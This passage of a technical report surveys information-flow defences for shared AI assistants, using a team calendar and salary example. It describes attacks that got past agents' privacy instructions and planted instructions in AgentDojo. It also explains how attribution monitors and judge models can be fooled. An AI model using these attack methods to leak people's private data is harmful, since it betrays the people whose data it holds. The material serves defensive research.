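The last request in the table could succeed if Ana agreed to release very little information. Costa and colleagues allow this by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. The planner can require a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and the software enforces this format. The label then records the answer's type as well as its security restrictions. A policy could let a yes-or-no answer about Ana's calendar go to the channel while still blocking free text about it.

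The number of possible answers limits how much each one can reveal. If every answer comes from a list of m options, then n answers can distinguish at most

mⁿ

possibilities. Yes-or-no answers therefore add up just as the agent's choices between a poll and a booking do, and seventeen of them can pin down any whole-number salary below 2¹⁷, or 131,072. With a list of ten options, five answers are enough for any salary below 100,000, because each can reveal one digit.

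Short answers protect much better against planted instructions than against leaks. A malicious command is hard to fit into the word "yes", but that word is a serious disclosure if the question was whether Ana is seeing a cancer specialist. Ana should therefore approve the question itself, such as whether she is free at a given time, as well as the form of the answer.

The software also has to count the answers. The types in FIDES don't do this, because a combination of two yes-or-no values is still labeled yes-or-no. Each private record should have its own counter, covering all sessions and everyone who might share answers. A generous limit is reasonable for Ana's availability. Sixteen answers would reveal whether she is free in each half-hour of an eight-hour day, but she may want her colleagues to know that.

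### Results on benchmarks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 against the planted instructions in AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against either system.

Under policy checks, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner subject to the same kind of checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% with GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the basic planner. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the figures were 61% and 44%. The researchers report these gains as 8 and 16 percentage points. An unprotected basic planner with o1 completed 84%, so the protection still substantially reduced task completion. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the office tasks but more than 40% of those in banking and Slack.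 The tests didn't include the restricted answer types.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with a planner that receives the labels and policies. The system, PRUDENTIA, has to give a reason before it inspects a variable. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data once, which may save the user from approving many actions one by one. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

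Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The legitimate tasks only involved upvoting or commenting on a post, so the agent never had to read hidden text to choose its next step.

The 2026 results for systems that commit to a plan in advance show a larger drop in completed tasks. With gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, Girrens and Wang found that turning on SPA's flow checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Successful attacks fell from four in 949 (0.4%) to zero. Most of the rejected plans passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data. A team that only wanted to keep its members' data apart could relax that requirement for some tools, but it would lose some protection against planted instructions.

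Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and ELBA on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. ELBA completed 8 to 10 with policies but took about three times as long as CaMeL.

All the standard attacks failed in the researchers' tests, even with policies off, so blocking them is weak evidence for a defence used with a current model. The researchers then simulated a worst case by making ELBA's sub-agents follow any planted instruction they read. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them, which is better evidence that the checks work when the model fails.

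### From one user to several

These benchmarks all concern one trusted user facing hostile content. In a shared assistant, the person making the request may be trying to get someone else's data. A plan fixed in advance doesn't protect against that, because the planner is supposed to follow the request. If Ben asks for Ana's calendar, the plan will fetch it, and only the rules on who can read it can keep it from him.

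The tests did not focus on those rules. In its AgentDojo runs, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. For most tools that send messages, the policy also let data go to people outside the data's reader set if the request came from a trusted context. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about its prototypes, includes a sample policy for Teams channels with the same exception. In a shared assistant, this exception would let Ben release Ana's calendar by asking for it. A builder has to remove the exception or limit it to requests from the data's owner.

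The mechanism carries over well, because the software can compare reader sets to decide what to hide, just as it compares levels of trust. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails, which include sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. Only Alex may read a text based on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied by itself.

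The completion rates don't apply to shared assistants, because AgentDojo's tasks rarely require combining data with different permitted readers, whereas a shared assistant may have to do this all day. The approvals that PRUDENTIA saves are also of limited help, since they mostly concern whether to trust data. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a general way to release private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. The closest evidence for a team comes from APPA's office scenarios, where completion fell sharply without side conversations for reading restricted data.

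## Finding out where generated text came from

If Ana's calendar is in the context, the basic tracking loop blocks every reply to the channel, even one that only gives the project deadline of 15 May from the wiki. To allow such a reply, the software has to determine that the calendar did not influence it.

Source attribution means working out which sources a piece of generated text depends on. Siu and colleagues use a function L to do this in their data-isolation rule, and they describe L as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

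### Why generated text has no record of its sources

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from the entire context. Attention is the part that moves information between positions in the text. A model can have more than a thousand attention heads, and each one gives every earlier token within its range a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of their information. The weights can be tiny, but the formula never makes them exactly zero. Every word of Ana's calendar can therefore contribute to a sentence about the wiki, and each word of that sentence becomes part of the context for the next.

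Attention weights alone don't establish which inputs mattered. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small change to an input can affect the output of a transformer, the design behind most language models, only through attention to that input. But it also proves that an attention head can attend heavily to an input without using it. In a constructed example of the opposite problem, a head gave an input a weight of about two billionths, yet a different value in that position would have reversed the answer.

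Asking a model whether an output reflects a given input is also unreliable. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it answered yes for more than 98% of the input-output pairs, although the output did not reflect the input in 12% to 14% of them. Larger models are more accurate, and three of them supplied the study's reference answers, but judging each input took about 13 seconds and 10,000 tokens.

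### Four questions that people confuse

Suppose Carla tells the assistant in a private message that Ben's raise starts in June, which the payroll system also records. The assistant later writes in the channel that the budget will be tighter from June.

| Question | Answer | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | Carla | Whether to trust it, and whether Carla had the authority to ask for something |
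| Whom is it about? | Ben | Whose privacy is at stake |
| Who owns the payroll record? | The company | Who may release that record |
| Which input caused the sentence? | Carla's message, the payroll record, or both | Whose permitted readers limit where the sentence may go |

Only the last answer belongs in L(y), the set of sources used in the flow check. A filter that searches for Ben's name checks whether the text is about him, so it would block a harmless reply saying that Ben wrote a certain wiki page but allow the sentence about the budget, which doesn't name him.

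Citations can also mislead. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish the sources that cause a statement from the sources that support it. If Ana's calendar has an entry for a hospital fundraiser and the assistant tells the channel that she is in hospital, the calendar caused the statement but no source supports it. A tool that looks for supporting evidence might therefore return nothing. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

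### Six hard cases

The calendar and the salary record can affect a message in ways that a search for copied text will miss:

| Case | What the assistant does in the channel | Why attribution is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Writes that Ana has "a health thing" on Thursday | The words differ from the calendar entry |
| Summary | Writes that the team has a busy week | Many entries contribute a little each |
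| A fact in two sources | Writes that Ben's raise starts in June, which is in both the salary record and Carla's message | Removing either source leaves the sentence unchanged |
| A fact the model already knew | Writes that Monday is a public holiday, which is also in Ana's calendar | The text matches the calendar even if the model did not use it |
| Influence without quotation | Opens a poll because Ana is busy | The action contains nothing from the calendar |
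| Disclosure by omission | Offers Thursday at nine, eleven or two | Only the missing ten o'clock slot reveals the appointment |

Mentioning the public holiday is harmless because the assistant could have written the same sentence without the calendar. A fact that appears in two sources is also harmless if everyone in the channel may read one of them. But Ben's raise appears in the salary record and in Carla's private message, and Ana may read neither. The software has to remove both sources at once to test whether the assistant could have written about the raise without restricted data.

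### Removing inputs and generating again

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, remove inputs by label, so all the copies with a forbidden label disappear together. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a reply y from the full context C.
2. The software picks a less restrictive label and keeps only the documents it allows. Call this reduced context C′.
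3. The software measures how well the model would have predicted y from C′. The label passes if U(y, C) − U(y, C′) ≤ λ.
4. The software tries still less restrictive labels until none of them passes.
5. The model writes a new reply from the reduced context, and the software gives it the new label.

U is the negative of perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability, and λ is the loss in quality that the operator will accept. In the project deadline example, removing the calendar hardly changes the probability of "15 May", so the new reply may go to the channel. The probability of "Thursday at eleven works" should drop, so that reply keeps the calendar's label.

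Step 5 is what protects the data, because perplexity averages over the whole reply and can hide a single revealing word. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, and removing the salary record lowers the probability of one token, part of Ben's salary, from 99% to 0.1%. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by only about 3.5%, which might well pass the test. Sending the original reply with the looser label would then leak the salary. A new reply written without the record can at worst omit the figure or guess it.

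In tests on synthetic personal details, news articles and agent conversations, Siddiqui and colleagues' method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the conservative label in at least 50%. In the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than one the model predicted by introspection in over 85% of cases. The search is guaranteed to find every minimal label only if adding documents never makes the model's answer worse, which isn't always true. It can also be slow, and *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it needs 16 to 64 additional model calls for a typical set of four to six security levels.

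A chat assistant can skip most of that search because it already knows the recipients. It can remove everything that at least one recipient isn't allowed to read, along with its own earlier text based on that data, and write one new reply. This is participant-aware retrieval applied after the original reply was written. The software can then use the test in step 3 to detect when the new reply may be worse than the original.

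The software should send the new reply whether or not the test passes. If it replied only when the calendar made no difference, Ben could infer from a missing reply that the calendar had mattered.

#### Scoring individual sources

Removal can also give each source a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the context into sentences and delete random subsets of them, with each sentence having an even chance of staying. After each deletion they compute the probability p of the original reply. They then fit a simple model to the results:

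log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

The software has to repeat the deletions for every reply. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids this by learning in advance how attention weights predict a deletion's effect.

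Deleting one source at a time fails badly when two sources contain the same information. If the software deletes only the salary record, the reply still mentions Ben's raise because Carla's message also mentions it. If it deletes only Carla's message, the raise still appears because of the salary record. Both sources then appear irrelevant, and if the software drops them from the list, it may treat the reply as readable by anyone.

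Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to prompts whose outputs repeated the value. They measured how often each method scored the real source above an unrelated passage, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Deleting one source at a time did so 54% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. ContextCite did so 65% to 90% of the time, probably because its random deletions sometimes remove all the copies together.

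### Choosing what the model may read

RTBAS, the system of Zhong and colleagues, estimates what the next step will need and hides the rest. It divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label, and goes through these steps before every tool call and every reply:

1. A screener picks out the regions that matter for the next step.
2. The software joins the labels of those regions.
3. The software blanks out every region that the joined label does not cover.
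4. The model writes its tool call or reply from what is left.
5. If the output is a tool call and the joined label breaks the policy, the software asks the user to confirm the call.

If Ben asks about the deadline, a good screener picks his question and the wiki page. The software blanks out the calendar, and the reply may go to the channel.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the numbered regions and lists the relevant ones. The other has the main model write a preliminary output, runs a small open model over the text, and feeds statistics about the small model's attention to a trained classifier. The classifier was right 81% of the time on test data.

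The researchers also wrote 37 privacy tests about payments, flights and shopping. A system that requested confirmation whenever private data was in the context made 11 unnecessary requests, compared with 3 for the language-model screener and 6 for the attention screener. Each screener also failed to request confirmation in 4 cases where the task properly involved private data. On a set of banking tasks, the screeners roughly doubled the cost and increased the time per task from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7.

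According to Zhong and colleagues, a screener's mistakes "cannot compromise security", because the model never receives what the software has blanked out. If the screener wrongly leaves out the calendar, Ben gets a worse answer, and if it wrongly includes it, someone gets an unnecessary question. This is right for the text of the reply, but the screener reads everything, so its choices can depend on restricted data. Ben could learn from a request for confirmation that the calendar was relevant, which is another reason to ask Ana in private.

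A builder should also correct the published pseudocode before using it. It redacts the conversation before the final reply but then passes the unredacted version to the model. A shared assistant leaks mainly through its replies, so copying that line would remove the most important protection.

### Comparing an action with its possible sources

NeuroTaint, the tool described in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines records of what an agent has already done. It keeps a graph of where each piece of data entered and which memory records it passed through. For every sensitive tool call, it compares the call's contents with each source that could have reached it, starting with the cheapest check:

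1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source.
2. It looks for a sequence of characters that the source and the call have in common.
3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are.
4. It repeats that comparison for short passages of the source, in case one relevant sentence is buried in a long document.

If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source. The third check could link "a health thing" to Ana's medical appointment. Tracing the poll and the missing ten o'clock slot would require asking the language model, because neither contains anything from the calendar to compare.

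The tool's developers tested it on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a tool call. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. Ten of the misses mainly involved repeated paraphrase or delayed reuse from memory. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's action but left little trace in the content. Most of the false alarms involved text on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could have known anyway, like the public holiday.

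NeuroTaint's final question has the same weakness as deleting one source at a time, because it replaces sources individually. If the salary record and Carla's message could each have led to an action on its own, replacing only one would not change the action. The answer is also only a model's prediction of what the agent would have done.

The audit adds about a quarter of a second for each step it examines, but it runs after the message goes out. An operator can learn from it on Friday that Ana's appointment reached the channel on Thursday. To prevent the leak, the operator would have to run the checks before the message goes out.

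### Measuring inside the model

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many bits of information flow from each part of the context to the output. A model converts each token into a list of numbers. GIF considers small random changes to the numbers for one passage and calculates an upper limit on how much the next token could reveal about those changes. In one example, an instruction hidden in a job applicant's CV contributed 82 bits to the hiring recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the neutral text.

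The researchers' Lean proof of the limit covers only small changes. Ana's calendar could be completely different, and the effect of a small change can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. If the model gives a 99.9% probability that Tuesday is full, slightly altering the numbers that represent the calendar hardly affects its answer, although an empty calendar would reverse it. Xu and colleagues proved that this kind of signal approaches zero as the probability of the model's answer approaches 100%. The problem is common, since Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens combined less than 1% of the probability in one in five outputs.

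Their own tool, Sightline, uses attention instead, because attention weights do not fade in this way. It runs a model once over the finished prompt and output and records how much each attention head attended to each input. A classifier then scores each input. It has learned from labelled examples which heads' attention to an input usually means that the output used it.

#### Setting the miss rate

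To choose the cut-off score, the operator takes n known cases in which an input did reach the output, one from each of n different programs. For a target miss rate α, the cut-off is the k-th lowest score among them, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 known cases and a target of 1%, k is 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If new cases resemble the known ones, the chance that a real source scores below the cut-off is at most 10 in 1,001.

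This calculation works for any scoring method, but a poor method has to set the cut-off so low that it hardly clears any inputs. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on calls to language models in open-source programs. The ranges cover four models:

| Method | Unused inputs it cleared while missing about 1% of real sources | Correct rankings with two extra copies | Correct rankings on the most confident outputs |
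|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming all inputs | 0% | Doesn't rank | Doesn't rank |
| Sightline | 44–66% | 99–100% | 91–96% |
| Attention screener from RTBAS | 15–29% | 84–99% | 83–89% |
| ContextCite | 15–19% | 65–90% | 89–90% |
| Deleting one source at a time | 13–19% | 54–69% | 84–89% |
| GIF, adapted to longer outputs | 1–12% | 63–74% | 63–75% |

Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It can use an open model to analyse a closed model's output with about the same accuracy, which matters because most companies can't inspect the attention weights of the model they pay for.

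Sightline's developers produced these results and implemented the rival methods themselves. The reference answers came from a vote among language models, though Sightline also found all 476 cases where the output contained a planted value word for word. Unlike a shared assistant, the programs in the test had fewer than two inputs per call on average and used most of them.

An experiment on AgentDojo tested Sightline with an agent, which is closer to the assistants this report covers. With a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real sources. When the researchers added a rule against consequential actions based on untrusted data, it blocked all 34 attack calls.

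### Which errors matter

If the software wrongly lists the calendar as a source, the assistant withholds a harmless message or asks Ana an unnecessary question. Her data may reach Ben if the software leaves the calendar off the list when the reply did use it. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so a builder can't use it to judge an attribution method.

Small miss rates add up. Take a reply that draws on the private calendars of five colleagues, where the software asks each owner it identifies for permission. If it finds each source 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

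1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Suppose an assistant writes a reply using five people's calendars, and its software identifies each source 98% of the time, independently of the others. In nearly one such reply in ten, at least one person's calendar would affect the message without the assistant asking that person. With twenty calendars, this would happen in 33% of replies. With five calendars and a 99% identification rate, it would still happen in 4.9%.

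A missed source doesn't always cause a leak. If Ben isn't allowed to see any of the five calendars and the software won't ask for permission, it only has to identify one of them to block a message to him. The risk is greatest when each source has different permitted readers, or when only one source is restricted. If 1,000 messages a year each depended on one such restricted source, a 1% miss rate would mean about ten leaks a year.

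Misses are also rarely independent. Xu and colleagues point out that the software tends to miss inputs to the same call together. For a call with five calendars as inputs, this makes the software less likely to miss at least one calendar but more likely to miss all five.

The average miss rate can also hide a higher rate among the outputs where misses do the most harm. In a separate analysis with an overall miss rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of real sources among the model's most confident outputs, which often include short answers such as "Tuesday is full". When the target was a miss rate below 1%, setting a separate cut-off for each confidence level met it at every level, and Sightline still cleared 43% to 61% of the unused inputs.

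### Whether an estimate may loosen a label

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these estimates. Siddiqui and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues use them to loosen labels, so that the assistant can send messages that the conservative join would block. NeuroTaint uses them only to raise an alarm for someone to investigate.

Loosening is meant to reduce label creep, and Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use a method like the one from Siddiqui and colleagues. If the miss rate is stated, an operator can also weigh it against the benefit. For example, a team might accept a 1% chance of revealing that someone is busy on Tuesday if the assistant became much more useful.

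*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, and the software that tracks labels as part of the small portion of the system on which security depends. In conventional systems, that portion either behaves predictably or fails with a probability that depends on how hard a cipher is to break. The paper objects to using language models to write or enforce security policies, because the models have no precise specification and attackers can design inputs to fool them. The same objection applies to a trained classifier that removes labels. Sightline's 1% is an average over cases that resemble the known ones, and it doesn't hold if Ben rewords his question until an answer gets through.

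The paper suggests graded labels as a direction for research. Each output would carry an estimate of how much information it contains about each source, instead of a label that either includes a source or doesn't. The reply about the deadline might have a high value for the wiki and a very low one for the calendar, and a policy could ignore values below a limit. The paper also suggests measuring the effect of removing or changing inputs, and tracing the model's internal mechanism closely enough to track information through it.

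GIF is a working form of graded labels, but the limit would be hard to set. Neutral text scored 16 bits in the CV example, so a limit of zero would flag nearly everything. A confident yes-or-no answer about Ana's health might score almost nothing, so a higher limit could let it through. The bits measure sensitivity to small changes, so they don't show how much private information a reply contains. Štorek and colleagues use the scores to select passages for a language model to judge, which is safer than using a fixed limit but brings back the risk that someone fools the judge.

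The best use of these estimates is to choose what to remove from the model's context before it writes again. A wrong estimate then mostly makes the answer worse, as long as the new reply contains nothing written from restricted data. But if the software instead relabels text that the model wrote with the salary record in its context, a wrong estimate can send Ben's pay to Ana. A team could reasonably accept that risk for free hours in a calendar, if the owners agree, but not for salaries.

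## Checking messages before release and allowing exceptions

Labels protect Ana's calendar only if the system has a release check that compares them with a message's recipients and holds the message back when they don't match. The check also needs to allow exceptions, because the assistant can't answer the meeting question unless Ana lets something from her calendar reach the channel.

### Where the check belongs

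Many privacy defences are instructions to the model, such as to ask the owner of the data before sharing it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an elaborate set of such instructions, which required the model to verify the sender of any request for information, ask the owner for consent and wait for an answer. The researchers got round these instructions by sending messages that didn't look like requests for information. They presented the disclosure as ordinary joint work, inferred facts from what the agent left unchanged, or split the request and the disclosure between two channels. These attacks extracted 44% to 76% of the sensitive items, compared with 2% to 3% for older attacks.

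The instructions failed because the model had to decide when they applied, and it based that decision on text the attackers had written. Ordinary software can inspect every outgoing message without having to recognise a request. FIDES works this way. In the loop that Costa and colleagues published, the code surrounding the model checks each tool call, although Shim and colleagues write that the model does the enforcing.

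The check has to cover every route by which information leaves the assistant. Kravchenko and colleagues check the recipients of chat replies like those of any other message. Edits to shared documents also need checking, including deletions, since removing the false entries from a list confirms the rest. Tool arguments are easy to overlook, but a calendar invitation shows its title to every guest, and a web search sends its query to the search company.

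Logs, memory and messages between agents can reveal a secret even when the final answer looks harmless. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three small open models working on tasks that involved private facts. The best of five guessing methods identified the secret 33 percentage points more often when it could read these internal records as well as the final answer.

### The release procedure

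Let y be the outgoing data, L(y) its sources and D its recipients. Before anything leaves the assistant, the software should do the following:

1. List everyone in D. For a channel, this includes future members who will be able to read its history. For a tool, it includes the company that runs the tool and anyone the tool passes the data to.
2. Work out the reader set of y by intersecting the reader sets of its sources.
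3. If everyone in D belongs to that reader set, send the message.
4. If not, find each source that some recipient may not read, and look for a permission from its owner that covers this release. If every such source has one, send the message.
5. Otherwise, block the message, have the model write a new one from data that all the recipients may read, or ask the missing owners in private.

Step 4 extends the data-isolation rule. For every source s in L(y) and every recipient d in D, either the pair (s, d) must be in the flow relation or the owner of s must have released this content to d. Carla's agreement therefore can't release anything from Ana's calendar.

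The software also needs a rule for messages whose history is incomplete. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, label such actions "unknown" rather than "allowed" or "violation", and their system blocks them. The system detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions. For one agent, blocking reduced the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. They also tie each approval to the exact action the person reviewed, so the software has to check again if the text or recipient changes.

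### What a permission has to specify

A permission like the one in step 4 is a declassification, a deliberate and authorised loosening of a restriction. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify such permissions by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system it is released, and when.

Leaving out one of these can make the others ineffective. In one of their examples, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. The policy limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits with each purchase until they have the whole number.

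In an assistant, a permission should also limit what happens after the release. MNC, the system of Xu, Fan and colleagues, attaches a contract to each disclosure:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

Here p is the purpose, r the recipient, F the fields that the disclosure may contain, ℓ its lifetime, φ the places it may go next, and μ whether anyone may save it to memory. Anything derived from the disclosure can keep these limits or tighten them, but never loosen them. Ana's permission might look like this:

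| Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may grant or withdraw it? | Ana |
| What does it release? | The start and end of her busy periods in working hours, for the next two weeks |
| Who receives it? | The team channel, as long as its members are Ana, Ben and Carla |
| For what purpose? | Choosing meeting times |
| When does it end? | When she withdraws it, or at the end of the project |
| Where does the release happen? | In the calendar software, before the model sees anything |
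| What may happen afterwards? | No forwarding outside the channel and no copies in memory |

The method in the last row adds protection that rewriting a message can't provide. The MNC study sent the same short text with and without an enforced contract, then attempted uses that the contract forbade, such as forwarding the text or retrieving it after it had expired. Enforcement cut the share of these attempts that succeeded from 99.9% to 0.4%, and 99.6% of the legitimate deliveries still arrived. The contract is enforced only inside the software, so once Ben has read when Ana is busy, he can still tell anyone.

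A permission can be standing, like Ana's, or cover a single message. In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, an exception covers one exact call and leaves all labels unchanged, so the next call needs its own exception. *Agent libOS* (2026) also ties each one-time release to the versions of the sources, so the approval no longer applies if the data changes before the message is sent. One-time approval is right for a salary figure, but for meeting times it would mean asking Ana every time, and people soon stop reading requests that arrive that often.

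### Answering the meeting question

With Ana's standing permission in place, the assistant can finally answer Ben's question about Thursday:

1. The model asks the calendar software for Ana's busy hours on Thursday.
2. The software checks the request against Ana's permission, reads her entries, and keeps only the start and end times. It labels the result as readable by Ana, Ben and Carla.
3. The model receives "busy from 10:00 to 11:00" and writes that Thursday at eleven would work.
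4. The release check finds that all the sources are readable by everyone in the channel, and the reply goes out.

Here the model proposes the release and the calendar software makes it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this division of work. Trusted code turns the proposal into a narrow value of a fixed type, such as a time interval, validates it, and never treats a free-text explanation as a release.

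The promise that the reason stays hidden can also be made exact. Let c₁ and c₂ be two possible versions of Ana's calendar, and let hours(c) be the busy periods in calendar c. The requirement is

if hours(c₁) = hours(c₂), then Ben observes the same thing in both cases

with "the same thing" meaning the same probabilities if the model's output is random. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss conditions of this form under the name delimited release. It is noninterference with one stated exception. The procedure above meets it as far as the reply's content is concerned, because no titles reach the model. An assistant that read whole entries and had instructions to keep the reasons to itself might not.

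If Ana is away at ten every Thursday for six weeks, her colleagues may guess from the times alone that she is having treatment. The MNC paper warns that deleting words like "medical" doesn't prevent this. Ana could reveal less if the calendar software named only one suitable slot, or reported that there was none. An eight-hour day has sixteen half-hour slots, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible lists of busy slots, but only seventeen possible answers of this kind. One suitable slot is enough to arrange a meeting, and naming only one is probably the better default for anyone who hasn't chosen to share more.

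### Who can trigger or shape a release

Declassification is robust if an attacker who manipulates the system can learn no more than one who only watches it. The attacker must therefore have no influence over whether a release happens or what it contains.

Integrity labels control whether a release happens, as in the earlier case where Ben wrote on the wiki that Ana had agreed to share her calendar. The contents of the release need the same protection. Suppose Ana agrees to post a note called "meeting times", but an instruction hidden in an email makes the assistant copy her appointment titles into the note first. Ana authorised the release, but the stranger who wrote the instruction chose what it contained. The calendar software should therefore produce the released value itself, and Ana's approval should apply only to that value.

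Costa and colleagues point out that their rule against untrusted influence on consequential actions is a form of robust declassification. In a channel, the builder has to decide whose messages count as trusted for each owner separately. For Ana's calendar, the builder might trust only Ana's messages.

Taken literally, this would prevent Ben from asking when the team can meet, since his question triggers a release of Ana's hours. But the question is harmless if he gains nothing by choosing what to ask. For example, it doesn't matter which day he asks about if Ana has released all her busy hours for the next two weeks. If she has released only one slot per question, however, he can piece together her calendar by asking about different times, like the attacker with the credit card. Narrow releases therefore need a limit on the total released as well as on each answer.

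### Averages and combinations

An average can be safe to release even when the salaries behind it are not. Under the join rule, the average pay of a twenty-person department is as restricted as all twenty salaries together, so releasing it needs the company's permission. As with Ana's hours, the condition is that any two salary lists with the same average must look the same to whoever receives the average. The condition refers to the original salaries, so it also rules out a program that copies Ben's salary over everyone else's before calculating the "average".

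Repeated averages are more dangerous, because two averages that are each safe to release alone can together reveal one person's raise. Suppose the average salary in the 20-person department is 50,000 in May and 50,300 in June, and only Ben's pay has changed. His raise is then 20 × 300 = 6,000. The company could publish the average once a year, when many salaries change together, and have the assistant decline to recalculate it on request.

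Facts that are harmless separately can also be sensitive when combined. Suppose Ben is allowed to see that Ana is busy on Thursdays at ten, and he also approves the team's travel expenses, which include her taxi to a hospital on Thursday mornings. Reader sets can't prevent him from connecting the two, just as they couldn't stop Ana from working out Ben's pay by subtraction. Unless the company has foreseen and forbidden the combination, the software has to record what it has already disclosed.

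A version of MNC keeps such an account. Let r(H) be the estimated risk that the disclosures in history H reveal the secret. A new disclosure d then costs

max{0, r(H with d added) − r(H)}

and the total cost may not exceed a budget B. With a budget of 0.1, the agents completed 42.1% of their tasks, and reading the internal traffic helped the best guessing method by 1.2 percentage points. With a budget of 1.0, they completed 56.7% and the advantage was 4.8 points. A larger budget increased the leakage without improving the work. The whole calculation depends on the risk estimate, which can't anticipate the taxi unless someone has told it that travel records matter. In a team, the account should also cover everyone who might compare notes.

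### FlowSeal

Shim and colleagues built their own defence, FlowSeal, around a release check. It protects the records of one person, the data subject, and has three levels:

⊥ ⊑ agent ⊑ ⊤

The subject's sensitive records have the highest level, ⊤, and outside destinations start at the lowest, ⊥. Once the agent has read a sensitive record, everything it writes is above ⊥ and can't go to an outside destination without a further check.

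An interceptor, which is ordinary software, examines every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to recipients the subject trusts and blocks calls to recipients on a blacklist. For any other recipient, it runs a separate language model that receives the protected records and the proposed text but none of the conversation. This model answers with one word, "safe" or "blocked". The researchers prove that no protected content reaches an unauthorised destination unless this model wrongly answers "safe".

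Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five rival defences, which leaked 13% to 55% under the three new attacks. The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested it with the attack that poses as joint work:

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
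|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Interceptor allows everything to unknown recipients | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Interceptor blocks everything to unknown recipients | 1.3% | 0% |

The last two rows show that without the separate model's judgement, the interceptor either leaks or stops all useful work. That model can miss a paraphrase, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. They also leave planted instructions out of their threat model, although the text that the separate model judges may contain some.

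Other designs give models less authority. *Agent libOS* lets a model veto a release or refer it to someone, but never permit it. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to evidence in a text but can't authorise the release by itself. These rules block more messages. They make sense for salary information, while FlowSeal's approach may be good enough for ordinary appointments.

FlowSeal also withheld information it should have shared. In a test where the owner would have consented, it delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

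A team has more than one data subject, so it would have to change the design to keep a separate list of trusted recipients for each owner. Ana may trust Carla with her calendar, but that doesn't determine who may see Ben's salary. The published definition also adds a recipient to the trusted group after the owner approves one release. A builder should record that approval only for the records the owner approved. Otherwise, one approval could give the recipient access to the owner's other records.

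### Permitted recipients and automatic labels

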